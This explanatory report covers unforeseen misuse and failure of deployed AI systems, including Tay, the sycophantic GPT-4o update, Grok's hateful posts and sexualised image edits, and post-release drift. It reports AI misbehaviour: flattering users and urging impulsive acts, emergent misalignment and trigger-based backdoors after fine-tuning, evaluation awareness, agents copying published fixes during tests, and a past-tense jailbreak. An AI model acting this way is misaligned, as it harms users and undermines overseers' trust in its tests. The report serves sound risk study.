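# Unforeseen misuse and failure of AI systems that change after release

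## What unforeseen misuse means and why it is hard to predict

AI products sometimes cause harm that their makers did not prepare for. A person may use a product for a purpose nobody planned, or the product may behave badly by itself in a situation that no test covered. An early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft expected Tay to get smarter the more people talked to it. Within 24 hours, a group of users had found a way to make it post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, and it already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, used by some 40 million people in China. Microsoft said it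 had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot user interacts with several connected parts, together called the deployed system. The user's message enters through an interface, such as an app, a website or, in Tay's case, a reply on Twitter. A filter, often a small separate program, may block the message if it asks for something forbidden. Otherwise, the system combines it with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the product's operator wrote in advance and the user usually does not see. Many products also add notes from earlier conversations, called memory.

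All of this goes to the model, a very large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) adjusted during training to turn an input into a useful output. The model may answer directly or first call a tool, such as a web search or an email account, and use the result. Another filter may check the answer before it reaches the user.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Different companies may train the model and run the system, so a shop's customer-service bot may depend on a model that the shop has never examined.

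Harm can start in any of these parts. According to MIT Technology Review, some of Tay's trouble seems to have come from repeating users' comments. A bot that repeats whatever a stranger types will post slurs no matter how well its makers trained the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

Initial training gives a model a broad base of patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and produces much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers check the result with evaluations, which give the model or the whole system a defined set of inputs and score the outputs. They also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system cause or assist harm so that the developer can fix the weakness. An evaluation covers only the inputs that somebody thought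 to include. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's findings depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. Testing that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Misuse and failure

Misuse is a person's use of a system to cause harm, or against its maker's rules. Failure is harmful behaviour of the system itself that the user did not seek. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email from a bank misuses it; someone who asks about chest pain and gets false reassurance meets a failure. Intent does not settle every case, since a person can break a product's rules without wishing anyone ill, and that is still misuse. (The EU's AI Act has its own term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.)

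The distinction between misuse and failure matters for prediction because someone who wants to misuse a system looks for gaps in its safeguards. When a developer blocks one method, that person tries another, which can be very simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. Failures can be just as hard to spot, even though nobody is trying to cause them. Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have seen no reason to delay their release.

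Tay involved both misuse and failure. People misused it by feeding it slurs, and ordinary followers who read the resulting tweets encountered a failure. Microsoft emphasized the "coordinated attack" in its account. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) focus instead on the developer, arguing that whoever releases software that changes in response to the public takes on an additional burden of care.

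### Three kinds of surprise

A harm is unforeseen if nobody imagined it before release, or if the developer imagined it but judged it too rare or too distant to prepare for. These are different mistakes, and a few invented examples show how each happens.

Some harms are unforeseen because nobody imagined them. For example, a recipe assistant gains a memory so that it can respect each household's diet. When a woman tells it that she is pregnant, it stops suggesting soft cheese and raw fish, and relatives who share the account work out from the menus that she is pregnant. The developer had thought hard about allergies and food poisoning, but nobody had considered that meal suggestions could reveal a secret.

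Sometimes a developer knows about a harm but expects it to be rare. For example, a pharmacy chain's chatbot might confuse two drugs with similar names once in every 20,000 questions during trials. The team considers the error negligible and releases the chatbot. Customers then ask two million questions a day, so the chatbot gives about 100 of these wrong answers daily.

A developer may also expect a harm but be wrong about when it will happen or who will cause it. For example, a company that sells a voice-imitation tool expects organised fraud in a few years, once the voices are good enough, and plans checks on bulk buyers. But in the first month, schoolchildren use the free version to call their schools in their parents' voices and report themselves sick.

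In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, the risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) sorts extreme surprises into similar but not identical categories: events that nobody knew of, events that other people knew of but the assessors did not, and events that the assessors judged to have a negligible probability. Tay seems to fit the second category. The AI commentator Azeem Azhar, cited by MIT Technology Review, thought that Microsoft should have stopped the bot from repeating comments and from responding to words such as "genocide". Microsoft did have filters, so the dispute is about what they covered. The critics were writing after the event, when omissions look obvious, but they seem right about the repetition. Someone with little experience of Twitter could have guessed that strangers would make a corporate account say offensive things if it repeated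 whatever they typed.

XiaoIce's good record may also have misled Microsoft. The company itself called the United States a "radically different cultural environment", and success with one public is weak evidence that a chatbot will do well with another.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem predates chatbots. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, gave the standard account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

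People learn about many of a technology's effects late because those effects do not exist until people have bought it and changed their behaviour around it. By then the technology is difficult to control because businesses, habits and political interests have grown up around it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. For example, scientists in Los Angeles did not work out until the 1950s that car exhaust was producing photochemical smog, and by then cars were in use on a vast scale.

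History shows that technologies can be controlled, so the dilemma cannot be literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that compares the dilemma with decades of experience, finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. They have done best where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. For example, a factory may use a new process but emit a substance that chemists already understand and regulators know how to limit. These democracies have done worse with versatile technologies, whose risks depend on how people choose to use them, and with fields so loosely defined that one name covers very different activities. The article puts artificial intelligence in that last group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

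Misuse and failure are even harder to predict for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, largely because these models have no fixed purpose. Engineers can work out what to test on a car brake from its intended use, but the same language model may draft a contract, debug a program and talk to a lonely person at night. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that people use such systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated, which makes it hard to assure safety across all of them. Testers have to choose a sample of uses before they know what all the uses are.

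Misuse is also hard to predict because so many people use these systems. At the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and use has grown since. These users have purposes and phrasings that no test team would think of. They also write in many languages, and safeguards sometimes fail when a request is in a language that was scarce in the training data. Because a small number of models now support products in health care, finance and education, a flaw that one user finds by accident may be present in all of those products.

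Some abilities also come to light only after release. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours training will produce, because they do not write a model's abilities line by line. Other companies then connect the model to tools or add software that lets it plan over many steps, so a model that could only describe a task can now carry it out. Real use can also contradict good test results. In one medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use (evaluation awareness), so a reassuring result may partly reflect how a model behaves when it is tested. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies Collingridge to this recent history and notes that many risks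 of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

### Changing a model after release

Collingridge's other claim, that change becomes slow and costly, fits AI unevenly. A great deal depends on where the model runs.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, tighten a filter or withdraw the model for everybody within hours, as Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. A hosted model has a very low control cost, far below that of nuclear power, which he saw as the clearest example of his dilemma.

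Even when a hosted model is easy to change, a sudden change can break the products that customers have built on it. Bengio and colleagues warn that repairs after deployment disrupt operations and that current post-deployment measures have limited effect. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and competition is one of the obstacles to changing course that Genus and Stirling find in Collingridge's work. A quick fix also doesn't undo earlier harm, since people had already read Tay's posts when Microsoft switched it off.

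With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them on a private machine. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall existing copies or make anyone install the new one. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual misusers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. That person can then retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, without being monitored. Collingridge's view that control becomes slow is too optimistic for these copies, because the developer no longer has any control over them.

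So developers have to do the useful safety work before release. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite found that removing harmful material from the training data could be ten times more effective against later harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

By the same report's estimate, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. If the gap stays that small, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model, where the developer can still shut it off, will probably soon appear in an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. People would have the months in between to learn about the ability.

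*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised people to prefer technologies they can correct, which means keeping several options open, moving in small steps, and favouring choices where mistakes show quickly and are easy to undo. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: making rules flexible enough to change as people learn more, and predicting earlier what might happen. Staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a small group, follows Collingridge's advice fairly closely because the developer learns about the system while it is still easy to control.

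Civil aviation gives some grounds for hope, because flying has become very safe even though nobody can calculate every path to a crash in advance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this safety to redundant safeguards, standardised designs, competent operators and close tracking of minor failures. Hosted AI has some of these advantages, since a fairly small number of technically able companies run the leading models. But the article also links the growth of knowledge to stable systems, and it warns that significant innovations make risks hard to analyse again. While an aircraft type may fly for decades with modest changes, an AI product can get a new model, new instructions and new tools within a few months, so experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

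## How an AI product changes after release

After release, the developer of an AI product can retrain its model. The operator can rewrite the system prompt or connect new tools, customers can train their own versions, and outside programmers can build software that runs the model in ways its developer never tried. These changes take anywhere from minutes to months, and the people who make them often test only the part they changed.

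### Further post-training

Initial training of a large model takes months, so developers rarely repeat it, but post-training is cheap enough to do regularly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. The company published this account after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

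The trouble began in reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which the model writes answers to a prompt and a set of reward signals scores them. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

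An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on signals that favour pleasing answers, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the pleasing signals carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.66. Two teams could each test a change that adds 20% and find that honest answers still score higher. With both changes in the same model, the pleasing signals carry 40% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70.

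OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its two accounts seem to differ on whether thumbs data was new to training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published a few days before the longer post, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and implied that thumbs data already shaped earlier training. The longer post called the thumbs signal "additional". The programmer Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used these clicks in this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

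Before release, evaluations of the updated model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions, and they seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused more on misuse by malicious users than on failure. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

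The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had just gone into the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on those clicks becomes more flattering and then does better on a test that counts them.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version. That took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not actively announced it, so people who noticed the new behaviour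 had no explanation for it.

People had also started using ChatGPT differently. OpenAI wrote that they were now asking for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about formatting a spreadsheet, so the same flaw would probably have done less harm in 2024.

### The system prompt

A system prompt is text, so the operator can replace it without retraining the model, and the new version applies as soon as the servers load it. Changing the prompt was therefore OpenAI's fastest remedy, but a bad instruction can also reach every user overnight.

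In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that feeds the bot. According to the company's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly brought back old instructions that xAI had retired. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

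xAI then looked for the responsible lines with ablations, experiments that remove one element at a time to see what difference it makes. It named three, which Willison (2025) quotes from the company's thread. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok followed these instructions by joining in. Tay had failed in much the same way. Two of the three lines look harmless on paper, and anyone who tried them on ordinary posts would probably have seen livelier replies and nothing worse.

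This account may leave out part of the cause. Over the 4 July weekend, before the faulty update, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Musk gave another explanation on 12 July. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success because of "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the general model underlying Grok. All three explanations could be partly right, since a prompt can only draw out behaviour that the model is able to produce. Only xAI has the data to determine how much each factor contributed.

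*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached Grok's users on X. In February, someone added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer publicly attributed the change to a single employee. The company reversed it once users pointed it out. xAI blamed another incident on "an unauthorized modification" and then published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

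In the February case, outsiders did the testing, which was possible because xAI let them read the prompt. Publishing the prompt would have helped less in July, because the retired instructions came in through other code and may not have appeared in the published text.

### New tools and memory

A developer or operator can also connect a model to a new tool, such as a web browser, for all users at once. Many new tools need no further training, because current models can learn to use one from a description in the prompt. OpenAI's release process includes red teaming for frontier models and for risky new features, but smaller additions may get less attention. A new feature can allow misuse that was impossible before, as Grok's image editing did.

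In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much such additions matter. They surveyed tools, better prompts, software that organises the model's work, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). They compared these additions by estimating how much extra training would have had the same effect. If a model trained with an amount of computing C and given the addition scores the same as a model trained with C′ without it, the addition has a "compute-equivalent gain" of C′/C.

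Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was given extra training to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so learning to use tools improved the smaller model as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computing would have. The extra training used only about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Asking a model to think step by step needed no training and, on many tests, improved results as much as a more than 9-fold increase in training computing would have, but each answer took about ten times as much computing to produce.

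Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training would, and fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million in computing, so 1% would be $500,000, which many companies could pay. The survey relied on other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are often limited to certain tasks. For example, a calculator that improves arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training may not improve essays at all.

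Those models are now old, but newer evidence also shows that a model's apparent ability depends on how people run it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated computer network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely. None of the models that AISI tested could finish the task until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads and writes). A developer that tests with a smaller budget may therefore conclude that its model lacks an ability that a customer using a larger budget could later discover.

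Tools also change how a model does a task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real software bugs to fix. In early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. Copying a fix only invalidates the score in a test, but in a company's own codebase it could bring in code the company has no right to use.

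Memory is harder to study because its effect builds up over many conversations. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which keep one conversation from influencing the next. This made the comparison fair, but it also kept the researchers from testing their suspicion that memory reinforces delusions.

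### Fine-tuning by customers

Many developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. A law firm might supply a few thousand contracts paired with good summaries and, often within hours, get back a private version that writes in its preferred style. The developer may screen the examples and run safety checks on the result. The customer usually tests the task it cares about, so the law firm will read summaries but is unlikely to ask the model for medical advice.

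Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it responds to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. When the researchers asked the new model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with almost none of the original GPT-4o's.

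The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests in which users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly harmful, so the faulty code alone cannot explain the result. Training on code that harms an unsuspecting user seems to have strengthened something more general, perhaps a tendency to act against people's interests.

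In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The broader misbehaviour also appeared mainly with the trigger, so a tester who did not know about the trigger could have approved the model.

The 20% figure does not describe ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers selected the eight questions, the training data were deliberately bad, and some other models showed a much weaker effect. Still, a customer could plausibly train a model on a large archive of careless code and would probably test it only on programming.

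### Software built around the model

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, often from different makers. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and stops it when the work is done. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted 10 to 18 releases a week for coding-agent harnesses, compared with less than one for established programming tools such as the VS Code editor. Programmers typically approved a proposed change within four hours. Most of these agents update themselves or prompt users to upgrade, so the agent a company approved one day may be different the next.

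Researchers disagree about how much these changes matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the problems on one coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's product. On another benchmark, a single model's score differed by nearly 48 percentage points between two harnesses.

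Many published comparisons of harnesses run each combination of model and harness only once, even though agents' results vary between runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. Changing the harness affected the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating the run did. On the larger set of coding tasks, most differences between harnesses were no more than 5 points. Liu and Han also report that 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model but nearly doubled its token use.

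The exceptions depended on which harness was paired with which model. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose long answers hit a length limit that OpenCode did not handle. With a DeepSeek model on harder tasks, OpenCode led one of those two by 14 points. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which describes a method for building harnesses automatically, found larger effects in computer security. A harness built for Gemma-4-31B raised that model's success rate by 32.2 points over a basic harness. But GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell by 12.2 points when it used a harness built for a different model.

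Liu and Han's result is more convincing than the leaderboard gaps because they repeated their runs, at least for replacing one finished product with another. A harness tailored to its model can clearly make a larger difference. These studies measure success at tasks, not harmful behaviour. If harm also depends on the combination of model and harness, which seems likely, neither the model's developer nor the harness's maker can rule it out by testing only its own part.

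### Measuring changes in hosted models

Outside researchers can detect some of these changes by asking a hosted model the same questions at different times. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from about 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%.

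Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt), not capability (what it can do with the right one). The programs failed to run because the June version put extra text around its code, and the study had not tested whether the code itself was correct. The first version of the study had also tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", without really checking the number.

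Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to their test in a revision, and the March version still scored 84%. Their test was easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which may explain why the results disagree. It drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have identified the easy composites and guessed at the rest.

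Both sides agree that the behaviour changed. When told to think step by step, the March version of GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just its answer. A business whose product depended on the written steps would have had to rewrite its prompts, even if GPT-4 had lost no ability.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots, fixed versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) therefore wrongly cites their programming result as a change "without any version change". Evidence of unannounced change has to come from a service whose name stayed the same.

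Such services are common. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. The name deepseek-chat, for instance, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. None lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in the published safety tests. Safeguards can also depend on the host. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service for programmers does not.

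Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour changed greatly between August and October 2025 under the same product name. They had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and hold 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT's models. In October they tested ChatGPT-5 through its API, the channel that programmers use, and compared the results with a benchmark run from August. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by roughly ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which suggests that the test itself had not changed.

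This comparison rests on only 14 opening prompts. The API name also ended in "latest", so customers should have expected updates. The change was an improvement, but anyone who relied on the August results in October would have misjudged the model. ChatGPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so a test of one can mislead people about the other.

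Chauvin and colleagues looked for much smaller changes. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every possible token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. They sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token back, and compared the average log probabilities in one set of 24 replies with those in the next. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody changes the model, partly because the computers process requests in varying batches, so the researchers flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They estimated that checking one service every hour for a year would cost 14 cents.

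Researchers followed 189 hosted services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of a little under one per service per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. A host may have changed the model, its software or its hardware, and the method cannot distinguish between these. The method can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, so some of the changes may have been too small for users to notice. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to explain the changes, although Nebius said it makes them regularly.

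Some claims of silent change have weaker evidence. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated GPT-4o snapshot, which should stay fixed, gave opposite results in May and June 2026. It concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But the paper has only eight runs from each month, and all eight June runs returned exactly zero, which a fault in the test software could also produce. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

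Gradual drift can also be modest. In the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score presidents' actions repeatedly. After 25 days, the scores of four of them had changed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which those four differed from other models on any single day. The 25-day changes overstate the drift because they include ordinary randomness and the effect of asking the questions in a different order.

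Randomness in the models' answers complicates all of these comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that in the study by Chen and colleagues, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. It adds that none of the drift studies it reviews, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, states how small a change it could have detected. The reversal in ChatGPT-5 is probably too large to be noise, but noise may explain a shift of a few points.

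*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers run their own tests on each update and block it if it fails. This requires a version that does not change during testing. Dated snapshots can provide one, though in 2023 OpenAI kept them available for only a few months. A product that requests the model by a name like deepseek-chat receives the new model before the customer has had a chance to test it.

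## Documented cases of harmful use and what was known beforehand

Since 2025, people have used AI products to make sexual images of strangers and to break into computer networks. Others have come to depend on chatbots for company, sometimes with terrible results. Someone had described each harm in advance, but some warnings were much more specific than others.

### Grok's image editing

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. When users mention its account in a reply, it answers publicly in the same thread. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that xAI added an "edit image" button in late December 2025. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), Musk announced on 29 December that users could edit any image on the platform with a single click. Users did not need the consent of the person pictured.

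Making a fake nude of a real person previously took four steps, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026): finding a capable tool, obtaining a picture of the target, generating the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the picture was often already posted and Grok published the result itself, so a user only had to type a sentence.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she noticed users asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (Reuters, 2026) describes her case and reports that, in ten minutes on 2 January, users made 102 requests to edit people into bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them and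 partly with seven more.

Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December by posting a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It used an AI model to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images (65%), including 101 that appeared to show children (0.5%). At those rates, Grok made about 3 million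 sexualised images in total, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

A random sample can differ from the whole by chance. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), measures the typical size of this difference, where p is the share found and n is the sample size. For p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, it is 0.34 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the share is within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which here is 0.66 points, or about 31,000 images. Allowing only for chance, the total is therefore between 2.97 and 3.03 million. For the images of children, the same calculation gives a margin of about 4,500, or a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. This margin is nearly 20% of the estimate, compared with 1% for the total, because the estimate is based on only 101 pictures.

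Classification error adds to the sampling error, and probably matters more for the larger figure. Red Hot Cyber reports that the CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of images that should have been flagged that the model did flag). If both were 95%, false alarms and misses would cancel out and the estimate of 3 million would be unchanged. But a precision of 91% and a recall of 99% also give an F1 of about 95%. The true number would then be 3 million × 0.91 / 0.99, or about 2.76 million, and the error would be almost eight times the sampling margin. The CCDH checked the images of children by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't find images the model missed.

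The total also depends on what counts as a sexualised image. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. Musk's own bikini picture would probably count. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photos of real people from images of invented people, or tell who had consented. The number of images that abused a real person must therefore be lower than 3 million.

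The New York Times made a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million. It used two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexual images of women, and the paper applied that share to the 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January. The sample was too large for sampling error to explain the gap between the two estimates. The Times counted only women, covered two fewer days and chose a conservative estimate.

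A third count supports the lower figure for women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers some 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these shares gives about 43% for women in minimal attire, close to the Times's 41%, although the periods barely overlap.

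xAI's first response to reports about sexualised images of children was a three-word statement to Reuters: "Legacy Media Lies." Grok's account did post that it had "identified lapses in safeguards", which news outlets quoted, but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its company knows. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, which also applied to subscribers. DW quotes the company as saying that it would also stop users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

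The restrictions helped, at least on X. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, reports that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. Charging for the feature would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that were sexual, so xAI had probably changed the safeguards too. But the standalone Grok app still produced sexual images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample remained accessible on X, and some images could be opened by direct link even after X had removed the post.

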